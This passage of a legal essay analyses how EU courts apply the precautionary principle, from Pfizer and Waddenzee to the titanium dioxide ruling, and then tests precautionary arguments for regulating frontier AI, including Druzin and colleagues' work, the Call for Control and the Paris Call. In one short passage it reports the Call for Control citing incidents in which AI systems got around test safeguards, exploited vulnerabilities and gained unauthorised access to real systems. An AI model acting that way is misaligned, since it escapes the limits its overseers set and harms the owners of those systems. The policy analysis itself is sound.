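The facts of *Pfizer* do not really support the second complaint. The Council had three studies on the suspected link between feeding virginiamycin to animals and resistance in people, reports from several official bodies, and a plausible account of how resistance spreads. The World Health Organization and others had recommended ending the practice. The Council had no conclusive proof that the practice produced resistance in people, and no measure of how often it did. The case is good authority for acting on a partly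 tested mechanism without a figure for its frequency, but much weaker authority for acting only on an argument that something might happen.

The same judges went further on the same day in *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), which concerned bacitracin zinc, another of the four banned antibiotics. The scientific committee had given no opinion on that drug before the ban. The Council relied on evidence about other antibiotics and banned products that were also used in human medicine. According to Times Higher Education, which reprinted the court's press release, the judges accepted this "horizontal approach". So an authority can sometimes rely on evidence about similar products, though that evidence is less convincing the more the products differ.

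### How far judges have stretched the test

The Court of Justice soon developed the hypothetical-risk test further in *Monsanto* (2003), a dispute about genetically modified food. It required national authorities to have specific evidence. As Ferri explains, that evidence must support a reasonable conclusion, based on the most reliable science available, that a measure is necessary to avoid potential health risks. Some scientific uncertainty may remain.

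*Waddenzee* (2004) came much closer to the strong version of the principle. Every year the Dutch authorities licensed boats to dredge for cockles in the Wadden Sea, a protected site for birds, and two conservation groups challenged the licences. The EU's Habitats Directive allows authorities to approve a project on such a site only after ascertaining that it will not damage the site's integrity. The Court of Justice interpreted this in light of the precautionary principle and held that an authority must order an assessment unless objective information rules out a significant effect. The authority may approve the project only if no reasonable scientific doubt remains about whether it will damage the site's integrity.

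This effectively puts the burden of proof on the fishermen, but it does so because the legislature wrote a strict approval test for a limited list of places. Even there, authorities can allow a damaging project for imperative reasons of overriding public interest if there is no alternative and the damage is compensated.

Two judgments from 2010 show what is enough to justify a milder restriction. In *Gowan*, the Commission had approved the fungicide fenarimol for only 18 months and only for certain crops, because of concerns that it disrupted hormones. The manufacturer argued that the scientific assessment supported a normal approval. The Court of Justice upheld the restrictions, holding that the concerns were not purely hypothetical. It also repeated that authorities need a comprehensive assessment based on the most reliable data, and that they may restrict a product if the results are inconclusive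 but real harm to public health remains likely should the risk materialise.

That last condition requires that people would probably suffer real harm if the event occurred, but the event itself need not be likely.

*Afton* (2010) concerned a limit on MMT, a manganese compound that refiners add to petrol. Parliament and the Council had introduced the limit while the Commission worked on a method for testing such additives. Afton, which produced MMT, complained that the Commission's impact assessment had not recommended one. The Court of Justice held that the assessment did not bind the legislature, which could rely on other information, and that the limit was a lawful precaution.

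Precaution can also justify harsh measures against people who have done nothing wrong. *Pesce* (2016), which Ferri examines at length, concerned *Xylella fastidiosa*, a bacterium found in dying olive trees in southern Italy. The Commission ordered Italy to remove the infected trees and every plant within 100 metres that could host the bacterium, including healthy ones that might never have become infected. The Court of Justice upheld the order, although scientists had found a significant correlation between the bacterium and the trees' rapid decline but had not proved that it was the cause.

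In *Nordic Info* (2023) the Court applied the principle to the movement of people for the first time. Belgium had temporarily banned non-essential travel to and from Sweden during the COVID-19 pandemic, and a travel agency that had cancelled its trips claimed compensation. The Court gave Belgium considerable discretion, telling the Belgian court to ask only whether it was evident, from what was known at the time, that milder steps such as masks, distancing and regular testing would have worked equally well. The case differs from the product cases because the danger of the virus was well established, and the uncertainty was mainly about which measures would work.

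### Why some measures failed

Authorities have also lost cases, often because they ignored the conditions in a particular law, skipped a required step or mishandled the evidence. Judges have rarely ruled against them simply because they thought the danger was too small.

*Fidenato* (2017) began when Italian farmers planted a genetically modified maize that the EU had authorised and Italy had banned. The authorities prosecuted them, and the Italian court asked whether a member state could adopt emergency measures on the basis of the precautionary principle alone. The Court of Justice held that it could not, because the law on genetically modified food allowed such measures only where it was "evident" that an authorised product was likely to pose a serious risk. General doubts might have been enough under Article 7 of the general food law, but the maize had already passed a full EU assessment,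 and the legislature had set a higher threshold for overriding that assessment.

National authorities have also lost cases because they had too little scientific evidence. Ferri mentions a 2004 judgment in which the Court found Dutch rules on fortified food unlawful, largely for this reason. The Court tends to examine national measures more closely than those of the EU institutions. That makes sense in a single market, where a country can use a health scare as an excuse to keep out competitors' goods.

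#### Fipronil and the neonicotinoids

In 2013 the Commission restricted four insecticides, fipronil and three neonicotinoids, to protect bees, after the European Food Safety Authority had identified risks and gaps in the data. The manufacturers sued, and the General Court decided both disputes on the same day in May 2018. It upheld the restrictions on neonicotinoids and annulled those on fipronil.

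The court decided the fipronil case, *BASF Agro*, on the Commission's failure to examine the benefits and costs of its restrictions, as its own guidance required. The judges described this duty as "no more than a specific expression of the principle of proportionality". An authority can't know whether a restriction is proportionate to its aim if it hasn't examined the costs. For the neonicotinoids, by contrast, the judges were satisfied that the Commission had considered the likely effects, and they accepted that the form and depth of such an examination were largely up to the Commission.

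Bayer appealed the neonicotinoid ruling, but the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in 2021 and again limited judges to looking for manifest errors. It is therefore harder for a company to challenge the science than to show that the Commission skipped a required step. But a victory like BASF's may be temporary. When a court annuls a measure because the Commission did no impact assessment, it does not rule that the product is safe, so the Commission could in principle do the assessment and adopt the same restriction again.

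*BASF Agro* also seems inconsistent with *Afton*, where the Court upheld a measure that lacked support in an impact assessment. The outcomes differ partly because Parliament and the Council were making a law in *Afton* and were free to go beyond the Commission's assessment. In *BASF Agro*, the Commission was restricting a product under powers that the legislature had given it, and it had published guidance on how it would do so.

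#### Titanium dioxide

The dispute over titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint and many other products, shows that a scientific mistake can be serious enough to invalidate a measure. In 2019 the Commission decided to classify certain powders containing the pigment as suspected of causing cancer when inhaled. It followed the opinion of a European Chemicals Agency committee that had relied on a study of rats.

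The General Court annulled the classification in November 2022. It found that the committee had left out relevant factors, including how the particles clump together in the lungs, when it judged the study's reliability. This mattered because heavy enough exposure to dust can overload a rat's lungs, and tumours that form under those conditions may be poor evidence of the substance's own effects. France and the Commission appealed, and the Court of Justice dismissed their appeals in August 2025.

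The case was about classifying a substance by its intrinsic properties, not about a provisional ban, so it is only indirect evidence on precaution. But it shows that judges' deference to authorities has limits. Authorities may act on an incomplete study if they acknowledge its gaps, but they should not treat a study as sound without checking the points that determine whether it is.

| Case | Measure | Evidence available | Outcome |
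|---|---|---|---|
| BSE (1998) | Ban on British beef exports | Ten human cases, probable but unproven link | Upheld |
| *Pfizer* (2002) | Ban on virginiamycin in feed | Studies of transferred resistance, no figure for its extent | Upheld |
| *Waddenzee* (2004) | Licences to dredge cockles | Possible damage to a protected site | Refusal required if reasonable doubt remains |
| *Gowan* (2010) | Short, limited approval of a fungicide | Signs of hormonal effects | Upheld |
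| *Afton* (2010) | Limit on a petrol additive | Unresolved concerns, no agreed test method | Upheld |
| *Pesce* (2016) | Removal of healthy plants near infected trees | Significant correlation, cause unproven | Upheld |
| *Fidenato* (2017) | Italian ban on authorised maize | No evident serious risk | Precaution alone insufficient |
| *BASF Agro* (2018) | Restrictions on fipronil | Risk to bees assessed, costs and benefits not examined | Annulled |
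| *Bayer* (2021) | Restrictions on neonicotinoids | Identified risks to bees, gaps in data | Upheld |
| Titanium dioxide (2022, 2025) | Classification as suspected carcinogen | Rat study, inadequately assessed | Annulled |

### How consistent are the judgments?

A table of famous cases is a poor guide to how often authorities win. Lawyers write about judgments that changed something, and authorities presumably drop some of the measures they expect the courts to reject. Researchers have tried to be more systematic, but their samples are also small.

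*Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) compared 15 laws and judicial decisions by the severity of the potential harm, the standard of evidence used and the kind of action that followed. It found no clear rule on how much uncertainty, or how serious a hazard, justifies precaution. The legislation did not follow the Commission's guidance consistently. The judicial decisions were more consistent and tended to require plausible evidence of a potential hazard.

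"Plausible evidence" is probably the best short description of the threshold in practice, but fifteen examples are too few to show how it varies between fields. Ferri, who analyses leading judgments from the 1980s to 2023, also finds that judges mostly defer to the authorities. He reports that the judges in *Pfizer* reviewed the science separately from proportionality, while later courts have often examined the two together. When they do, precaution serves less as a separate test than as a reason to give the authority more latitude when judges ask whether a measure was necessary or too burdensome.

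### Can the principle force authorities to act?

In almost all of these cases, someone challenged a measure that an authority had taken. The principle is much harder to use against an authority that has done too little. The judges in *Artegodan* wrote that precaution requires appropriate measures, but left the level of protection largely to the authorities.

The clearest success concerned paraquat, a highly poisonous weedkiller that the Commission approved for use across the EU in 2003. Sweden challenged the approval, and the Court of First Instance annulled it in 2007. The Commission's file contained no assessment of studies suggesting a link with Parkinson's disease. The judges held that, in principle, a pesticide cannot be approved if solid evidence reasonably raises doubts about its safety, even if the science is unsettled. It helped Sweden that the pesticides law already required proof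 that products were safe, and that a member state can challenge an EU measure without showing that it is individually affected.

The principle can also stop a national government from weakening existing protection. In *PAN Europe* (2023), an environmental group and others challenged Belgium's use of an emergency clause to allow pesticides containing substances that the Commission had prohibited. The Court of Justice ruled that the clause did not permit this. As Ferri observes, precaution here reinforced a rule that governments might otherwise have made ineffective through repeated exceptions.

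#### The weedkiller on trial

The *Blaise* case (2019) began when opponents of glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, entered a shop in the French department of Ariège and damaged weedkillers containing it (Paulini 2020, *Fact or Fiction*). When prosecutors charged them, they pleaded necessity and the precautionary principle. The criminal court in Foix asked the Court of Justice whether the EU's pesticides regulation was itself compatible with the principle.

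The defendants argued that the regulation did not define "active substance" precisely enough, neglected the combined effects of several chemicals, let manufacturers supply the safety studies for their own products, and exempted finished products from long-term tests for toxicity and cancer.

The Court accepted that the precautionary principle binds the legislature. When Parliament and the Council make rules on pesticides, they must therefore give the authorities a framework that provides enough information to assess the risks to health. The Court found that the regulation did this. It accepted that manufacturers should pay for and submit the studies, because they have to prove safety and the authorities must examine the evidence independently and consider other research. It also held that the law did not exempt finished products from the assessment of long-term effects, as the defendants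 had claimed. An authority may approve a product only if the evidence is sufficient to rule out the risk of long-term harm.

A law could in theory be invalid because it was not precautionary enough, but only if it were badly deficient. The judges reviewed the regulation as written, not whether national officials applied it properly. *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* finds the Court's restraint legally tenable and appropriate, but argues that it leaves out the most important part of precaution, which is the political dispute over whether an uncertain risk is worth taking.

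The manifest-error standard also makes such challenges harder. The discretion that protected the Council's ban on virginiamycin also protects an institution that studies a danger and decides to wait. A claimant would have to show a plain mistake, such as the missing assessment in the paraquat file. It would not be enough to show that a more cautious decision would have been reasonable.

#### Who can bring a case

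Most people lack standing to challenge a precautionary measure directly in the EU courts. Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a private person who challenges general EU legislation must normally show "direct and individual concern". Since *Plaumann*, a 1963 case about import duties, individual concern has meant that the measure must affect the claimant because of attributes or circumstances that set them apart from everyone else.

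Pfizer passed this test because it had already applied for a new authorisation of virginiamycin, and the ban cut short a procedure in which it had specific rights. A patient who might later need a streptogramin would have had no comparable claim. The test therefore favours companies with a product to defend over the much larger number of people whom weak regulation might endanger.

In *Carvalho* (2021), the Court of Justice confirmed how strict the rule is. Families from several EU countries, Kenya and Fiji, and a Swedish association of young Sámi, challenged the EU's climate laws of 2018. They argued that cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030 was too little to protect their fundamental rights, and described how droughts, floods and heat affected their work and homes. The Court dismissed the case without considering whether the target was adequate. It held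 that although climate change might affect each claimant differently, this did not distinguish them individually in the way *Plaumann* requires. The claimants objected that, on this reasoning, the more people a measure harms, the fewer can challenge it. The Court replied that it could not set aside a condition written into the treaty.

People without standing can try to raise the question in a national court, but they need a case there in which the EU law matters. The national court may then refer the question to the Court of Justice, as the court in Foix did, but they cannot refer it themselves. Environmental organisations that meet certain conditions can also ask an EU institution to review an administrative act that may breach environmental law, and go to court if it refuses. This procedure does not cover legislation.

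## Who makes the precautionary case for frontier AI, and how does it run?

Some people who want strict rules for frontier AI name the precautionary principle, so readers can check their reasoning against the treaties and the cases. Others make the same kind of argument without naming the principle. They say the harm could be very serious, nobody can yet tell how likely it is, and governments should act before they have proof. The main political statements of autumn 2026 mostly take this second approach, including one that the President of the European Commission signed.

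### Those who name it

The European Parliament applied the principle to AI in February 2017, in a resolution on robotics that Druzin and colleagues quote. Parliament wanted the Commission and the member states to oversee these technologies from research to market, "after appropriate safety evaluations in compliance with the precautionary principle". Such resolutions are not binding, and Parliament asked for little more in this passage than testing before sale.

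Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI, uses the precautionary principle as advice to researchers. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues write that "following the precautionary principle" they see a strong need for safer alternatives to AI agents, systems that pursue goals by taking actions. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals. A laboratory can choose a safer design for any reason, so this use of the principle would have to pass a legal test only if a government made the design compulsory.

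### The argument from international law

Druzin and colleagues make a much more detailed case. They ask whether international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They think existing rules do not cover this danger. The AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to stop certain high-risk systems, but does not deal with extinction directly.

Advocates of precaution look to the law because they don't think developers can restrain themselves. Companies and countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by continuing development whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone held back. There may also be only one chance to get it right. Climate policy leaves some room for trial and error, but if people lost control of an AI system, they might never regain it.

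To derive a legal duty from this, Druzin and colleagues have to show that the precautionary principle covers AI, that AI poses the kind of risk that triggers the principle, and that states must then act.

#### Does the principle cover AI?

Druzin and colleagues have plenty of support for applying the precautionary principle to the environment. Treaties on climate change, biodiversity and the sea contain it, and in 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making it customary international law, which binds states even without a treaty. To extend the principle beyond the environment, Druzin and colleagues cite agreements on chemicals and food safety, a leading textbook and the *Artegodan* judgment. They also argue that precaution was always partly about protecting people, because the Rio Declaration put human beings at the centre of its concerns and its 1972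 predecessor mentioned the right to life.

Druzin and colleagues cite fairly strong contrary authorities in their footnotes. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body found that outside environmental law the principle "still awaits authoritative formulation". A WTO panel added in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a principle of general or customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who supports a robust duty of precaution for the environment, concluded in 2007 that the duty does not extend beyond the environment in general international law.

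The argument from purpose doesn't overcome this. It explains why states adopted the principle, but international law depends largely on what states have accepted, and they accepted the principle in treaties about particular dangers. *Artegodan* is good authority for applying precaution to human health within the EU, but it doesn't bind the United States or China, where most of the leading developers are based. An EU legislator, however, doesn't need the international argument.

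#### Is a risk above zero enough?

Druzin and colleagues divide risks into those that scientists agree exist, those they accept as possible but cannot quantify, and those whose existence they dispute. The group puts extinction caused by AI in the last category, but thinks the alarm among leading experts is enough to meet the Rio Declaration's threshold of "threats of serious or irreversible damage". They compare this to the position of the small island states, whose representative told climate negotiators in 1991 that "the proof, we fear, will kill us."

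The comparison only partly fits. By 1991 scientists had measured the rise of carbon dioxide for more than thirty years and understood how the gas traps heat. They were unsure how fast the warming would come and how much of it people had already caused. The islanders were asking governments to act on a well-supported mechanism whose effect was of uncertain size, as the Council did with antibiotics in animal feed.

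The authorities that Druzin and colleagues rely on also require more than a risk above zero. The law of the sea tribunal said its precautionary duty applies where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". The United Nations Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, refers to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life. Both tests resemble the EU courts' rule against acting on mere conjecture. The argument would be stronger if it relied on the evidence for a mechanism instead of the claim that the risk is above zero, though that evidence would still need to be assessed.

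#### Must states act?

Druzin and colleagues point out that the Rio Declaration uses mandatory language, since uncertainty "shall not" be a reason for delay, but this only removes an excuse for waiting. Their argument from the law of the sea tribunal is stronger. In its 2011 opinion, the tribunal linked precaution to due diligence, a state's duty to take appropriate care over activities it controls. It required states that sponsor seabed mining to take all appropriate measures to prevent damage, even where the evidence was incomplete.

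They also cite the same tribunal's 2001 order in a dispute over the MOX plant, a British nuclear fuel factory. The judges held that "prudence and caution" required Ireland and the United Kingdom to exchange information about the plant's risks. A duty to share information is easier to apply to AI than a duty to restrict the technology, because governments can share warnings about a danger before they agree on how large it is.

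They move from the weak version of the principle to the strong one when they discuss the burden of proof. They concede that reversing the burden lacks sufficient international support, and note that the International Court of Justice rejected a reversal in a 2010 case about pulp mills. Yet they call it logical to transfer the burden to AI developers, and say that no AI product should reach the market until its potential adverse effects, including any existential threat, "are fully understood".

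Advocates of precaution have a sound practical reason to want developers to test their models and disclose the results, since developers have most of the information about them. One judge of the International Court of Justice made the same observation about states that test nuclear weapons. But this doesn't justify requiring developers to fully understand a model before they sell it, because no developer could meet that requirement. The judges in *Pfizer* rejected a demand for zero risk for much the same reason.

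#### What about the benefits?

Critics object that AI's benefits are certain while the existential danger is speculative. The legal scholar John McGinnis would put off any regulation aimed at that danger until regulators know more. Druzin and colleagues reply that the Rio Declaration requires measures to be *cost-effective*, which is different from passing a cost-benefit analysis. A cost-effective measure reaches a chosen goal at the lowest cost, while a cost-benefit analysis also tests whether the goal is worth that cost.

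The precautionary case also draws on Sunstein, whom many critics of AI regulation cite. Sunstein opposes the strong version of the precautionary principle, but he accepts an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic dangers whose probability nobody can assign. For these, he favours a large margin of safety, asks for less evidence that harm is probable, and wants regulators to choose the least costly means. So it is a mistake to cite him as an opponent of all precaution against catastrophe.

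But the distinction supports their case less in EU law than they suggest. They are right, citing the Commission's guidance, that proportionality is more than an economic calculation. But the same guidance requires officials to examine the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, and the General Court annulled the fipronil restrictions because the Commission had not done so.

Druzin and colleagues also leave open what form regulation should take. Without a specific measure, nobody can judge whether it is cost-effective.

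### The right to life in Strasbourg

Druzin and colleagues turn to human rights law partly because it has courts to apply it. An international tribunal that can rule on AI and precaution in general may be hard to find, but several can hear complaints about the right to life. In Europe, the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is not an EU court, hears them under the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 2 of the Convention protects life, and Article 8 protects private and family life.

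Human rights treaties bind states, not companies, so a developer can't violate the right to life directly. But states have **positive obligations**, which are duties to protect people from dangers that others create. The European Court of Human Rights has applied these to industrial activities and even to natural disasters. Druzin and colleagues reasonably infer that these duties would apply whether a threat to life came from a developer's negligence or from a system that nobody controlled.

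A more important question is how certain the threat has to be. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), a case about police protection, the court asked whether the authorities knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of a particular person. Druzin and colleagues consider this test too narrow for dangers to society at large. They cite later cases on dangerous activities, which they say covered threats that had not yet materialised.

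The facts of the leading cases don't fit that description well. *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004) was about a rubbish tip in Istanbul where methane exploded in 1993 and killed 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities of this danger two years earlier. In *Budayeva v Russia* (2008), mudslides killed people in a town where they were a familiar hazard, after officials had failed to repair the defences despite warnings. These judgments concern prevention, because the authorities knew about the danger and did too little. They are useful to advocates of AI rules mainly because they require a legal framework for licensing, operating and supervising an activity once its danger is known.

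#### *Tătar* and the gold mine

*Tătar v Romania* (2009) is closer to precaution, and the judges used that word. A father and son lived near a plant in Baia Mare that extracted gold with sodium cyanide. In January 2000 a dam broke and released contaminated water into the rivers. The family blamed the pollution for the son's asthma.

The judges found no proof that the plant had made his asthma worse. They still ruled against Romania because the authorities had not properly assessed the plant's risks or informed people living nearby. They cited the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty should not delay effective and proportionate measures.

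The ruling in *Tătar* supports Druzin and colleagues on an important point, since it shows that a state can violate human rights without anyone proving that a particular illness came from a particular source. But the judges decided the case under Article 8, not the right to life. Cyanide is a known poison, and the spill had already happened. The judges enforced a duty to study the danger and tell the public, not to close the plant. By analogy, someone whose government never had frontier models evaluated might have an argument, but the ruling would give little support to someone who wanted the models banned.

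An older case, *Balmer-Schafroth v Switzerland* (1997), is less encouraging. People living near a nuclear power station wanted a court to review the renewal of its licence. The Strasbourg judges rejected their complaint because they had not shown that the station exposed them to a danger that was specific, grave and, above all, imminent. The case concerned access to a court, not the right to life, but the residents feared an improbable catastrophe from a complex technology, as an AI claimant would.

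#### *KlimaSeniorinnen* and distant harm

*Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v Switzerland* (2024) is the strongest modern precedent for a duty to regulate. An association of older Swiss women complained that their government was doing too little about climate change, which exposes them to more dangerous heatwaves. The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 8 because Switzerland had gaps in its legal framework, including no quantified limit on national emissions, and had missed earlier targets. The judges left governments wide discretion over how to cut emissions but less over whether to aim for adequate cuts.

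So a state can breach the Convention by regulating a slow, widespread danger too weakly, even if its own contribution is small. The association also had standing, which the EU courts denied to the families in *Carvalho*.

The judgment is hard to apply to AI. The judges relied on reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which express a broad scientific consensus, while Druzin and colleagues start from the premise that there is none. The court did not decide whether the right to life applied, but said that this would require a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat to life, with some closeness in time to the harm. The individual women failed to show that climate change affected them seriously enough for them to complain in their own names, and the court tied the association's standing to the special features of climate change.

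On the same day, the court rejected *Duarte Agostinho*, in which six young Portuguese people sued Portugal and 32 other states over climate change. It refused to hold the other states responsible for the effects of their emissions on people in Portugal. Druzin and colleagues argue that states must address threats to life that arise on their territory and harm people elsewhere, citing a supporting opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. But under *Duarte Agostinho*, a resident of Lisbon would have trouble suing France in Strasbourg over a model developed in Paris.

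The Human Rights Committee's decision in *Daniel Billy v Australia* (2022) raises a similar difficulty. Druzin and colleagues cite it to show that a threat to life need not be imminent, because the Committee considered what rising seas might do to the Torres Strait Islands in 10 to 15 years. But the Committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. A claim that dangerous AI is a decade away could fail for the same reason, and anyone who thinks it is close has to prove that.

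Human rights law therefore gives better support for a duty to investigate frontier AI than for a duty to restrict it.

### Those who argue without the name

In her State of the Union speech on 16 September 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for Europe to "pace the frontier" (Soares and Jahangir, *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*, 2026). Her stated reason was the disruptive potential of frontier AI models (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). Her plan was modest. She would bring the main laboratories together to discuss how Europe can support efforts the industry has already begun, according to the European Commission's summary of the speech, *State of the Union 2026* (2026).

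Von der Leyen presented safety as a condition of progress: "Without addressing these risks, we will never be able to unlock AI's possibilities." This differs from the usual precautionary argument, in which society gives up benefits to avoid a danger. Soares and Jahangir note that US officials and technology executives argue that slowing down could give China an advantage, an objection that von der Leyen's argument only partly answers.

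#### The Call for Control

Five days later the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which does not contain the word "precaution". Von der Leyen signed it, as did political leaders from eight EU countries, including Germany and Spain, and from other countries, including Canada, Kenya and Singapore.

The signatories give two kinds of reason. They first cite incidents in which AI systems have got around the safeguards of tests, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems. A government that responds to known incidents is practising prevention. But they also write that development "could outpace our ability to manage emerging risks" and that everyone "must act now". This second reason is precautionary, because the signatories want action against dangers that people do not yet understand.

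Their demands are milder than the title suggests. They want companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. They also want UN member states to consider a new international institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" but would not impose a halt.

#### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of political leaders and AI executives, after which the Élysée published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Macron wrote in a post, reproduced in Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), that developing the technology must also mean anticipating and mastering its risks. This is close to the original meaning of *Vorsorge*, though neither the post nor the declaration mentions precaution.

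The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks, and to setting up mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, even during training and internal use.

The declaration is most precautionary where its signatories recognise the value of sharing information about "material precursor signals of serious harm", as well as about harm that has occurred. They also name loss of control as a risk to manage. Stanciuc reports that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and that the French safety organisation CeSIA complained it was too weak. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

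#### The Commission's own advisers

A week later the Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group issued a joint statement, a step the Commission itself called unusual, according to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026). The statement's abstract, in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, doesn't name the precautionary principle either, but it uses the principle's vocabulary. The advisers want lower-risk uses to proceed faster, and they want stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for "high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult-to-reverse deployments".

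Reversibility matters because it affects how much harm waiting can do. If a company can withdraw a faulty chatbot in an afternoon, regulators can safely wait for faults to appear and learn from them. They can't safely do that if thousands of organisations have built a system into their power supply. The advisers therefore apply the distinction between reversible and irreversible harm to deployment, whereas Druzin and colleagues apply it mainly to extinction. The advisers' argument doesn't depend on extinction being possible.

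In one sentence they go further and call safety and security "absolute prerequisites for AI development and deployment". Read literally, this is the strong version. But they also ask for a "proportionate, risk-based approach", so they probably don't mean that developers must prove every model safe before training it.

#### Developers and campaigners

Some developers have proposed limits on themselves. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the two said they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than give up human control.

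OpenAI has suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that developers could easily game it. The disagreement matters because a limit on AI capability needs something as measurable as the doses for which toxicologists set safe limits.

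Campaigners have asked for much more. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems, during which developers would agree on protocols to make their systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop, but no pause followed.

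In October 2025 the institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only with "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The statement does not use the word "precaution", but its demand follows the strong version of the principle more closely than anything the governments have signed.

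### Which version does each demand need?

These demands share a pattern of argument but little else, and someone who accepts the weak version of the principle can support some of them and reject others.

| Demand | Example | Version needed | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Call for Control | Weak | The results of the tests |
| Limits on capability | Altman and Brockman's proposal | Between weak and strong | Adequate safeguards before passing each limit |
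| Moratorium | Open letter of 2023 | Strong, for a limited time | Safety beyond a reasonable doubt |
| Ban on superintelligence | Statement of October 2025 | Strong | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support |

Testing is the easiest measure to justify. Its purpose is to reduce uncertainty about the danger, so an opponent can hardly object that the danger is unproven. The signatories of the Call for Control left open the harder question of what happens when a model fails. If the developer may release it anyway, the test only provides information, but if a failure blocks the release, the test becomes a form of prior approval, and someone has to decide in advance which results are acceptable.

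Limits on capability resemble Stewart's margin-of-safety rule, but they also reverse the burden of proof at each limit, where development stops unless the developer shows that its safeguards are good enough. This is milder than a general reversal, since developers can work freely below the limit. However, Altman and Brockman proposed an agreement between laboratories, which the companies would have to enforce themselves. Druzin and colleagues would expect such an agreement to be fragile, because each party has a reason to break it.

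A moratorium can be a precautionary measure in the Commission's sense if it is provisional and research continues while it lasts. The 2023 letter met the second condition, since developers were to spend the pause on safety work. But its fixed six-month period fits the Commission's guidance poorly, because the guidance ties a measure's length to scientific progress. The standard of reasonable doubt is also very strict. The Court of Justice applied a similar standard in *Waddenzee*, but to projects on protected nature sites and under a law that required it.

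The ban on superintelligence has no end date, which suits the guidance better. The first condition for lifting it, scientific consensus, is more demanding than anything in the EU cases, because a few determined dissenters could keep the ban in place indefinitely. The second, public support, fits the Commission's view that how much risk to accept is a political decision, though it has nothing to do with proof. The statement's signatories leave that decision to the public, whereas EU law gives it to the legislature and the authorities it empowers.

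Unlike testing, a ban also faces the objection that a less restrictive measure might protect people equally well. Its advocates would have to explain why testing, limits and supervision could not do so. One answer is that there may be only one chance, but this depends on a prediction about how superintelligence would behave.

### What does the European term add, and what does it cost?

An advocate in Europe who relies on the precautionary principle has a good answer to the complaint that nobody has proved the danger, because the EU courts have rejected that complaint for decades. If the legislature adopts a precautionary rule for frontier AI, judges will generally annul it only for a manifest error, a missed procedural step or a clear breach of proportionality. The principle also already describes what a responsible measure looks like, which makes it harder to dismiss the advocate as someone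 who simply dislikes technology.

The same case law sets conditions for using the European principle. Opponents can ask a campaigner who invokes it for a scientific assessment, a comparison of costs and benefits, and a plan for review, none of which an open letter needs. Relying on the principle also narrows the subject, because many supporters of strict AI rules also want to prevent job losses and election manipulation, where EU precaution is of doubtful use.

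Invoking the precautionary principle by name can also lose support abroad. In the dispute over hormones in beef, the United States denied that the principle was part of customary international law and preferred to call it an "approach". American critics of AI regulation already use the term as a criticism. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, warned in 2019 that applying the principle to AI would hold back growth and social progress. Leaders from Canada to Kazakhstan would probably find it easier to sign a call for testing and oversight that doesn't invoke a contested European doctrine.

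Avoiding the language of precaution also has a drawback. The developers that signed the Paris Call agreed to support independent evaluation of their models where this is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but the signatories did not say what should happen when nobody knows how large the risk is. The precautionary principle is meant for that situation. Without it, or some other rule for acting under uncertainty, a company that finds an ambiguous warning sign in its own model could argue that the known risk is too small to justify outside evaluation.

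## Do the EU's AI rules already contain the principle?

The signatories of the Paris Call have no rule for a danger of unknown size, but the EU's binding legislation on AI might supply one. The AI Act does not name the precautionary principle in its articles or in its recitals, the numbered explanations before the articles of an EU law. Vargas and De Gregorio (2026), in *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation*, observe that EU digital policies of the past decade do not formally invoke it. The exception is the voluntary Code of Practice, which names it in one recital.

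The EU's AI rules do not name the precautionary principle, but they may still contain it. The Court of Justice upheld the ban on British beef without mentioning precaution, and the judges in *Artegodan* called it a general principle, which applies whether or not a legislator repeats it. How the rules treat unproven dangers is a more useful test.

### What the legal bases imply

Parliament and the Council adopted the AI Act under two articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Most of the Act is based on Article 114, which covers the internal market. Article 16, which covers the protection of personal data, is the basis for only a few rules about policing, such as the restrictions on live facial recognition in public places.

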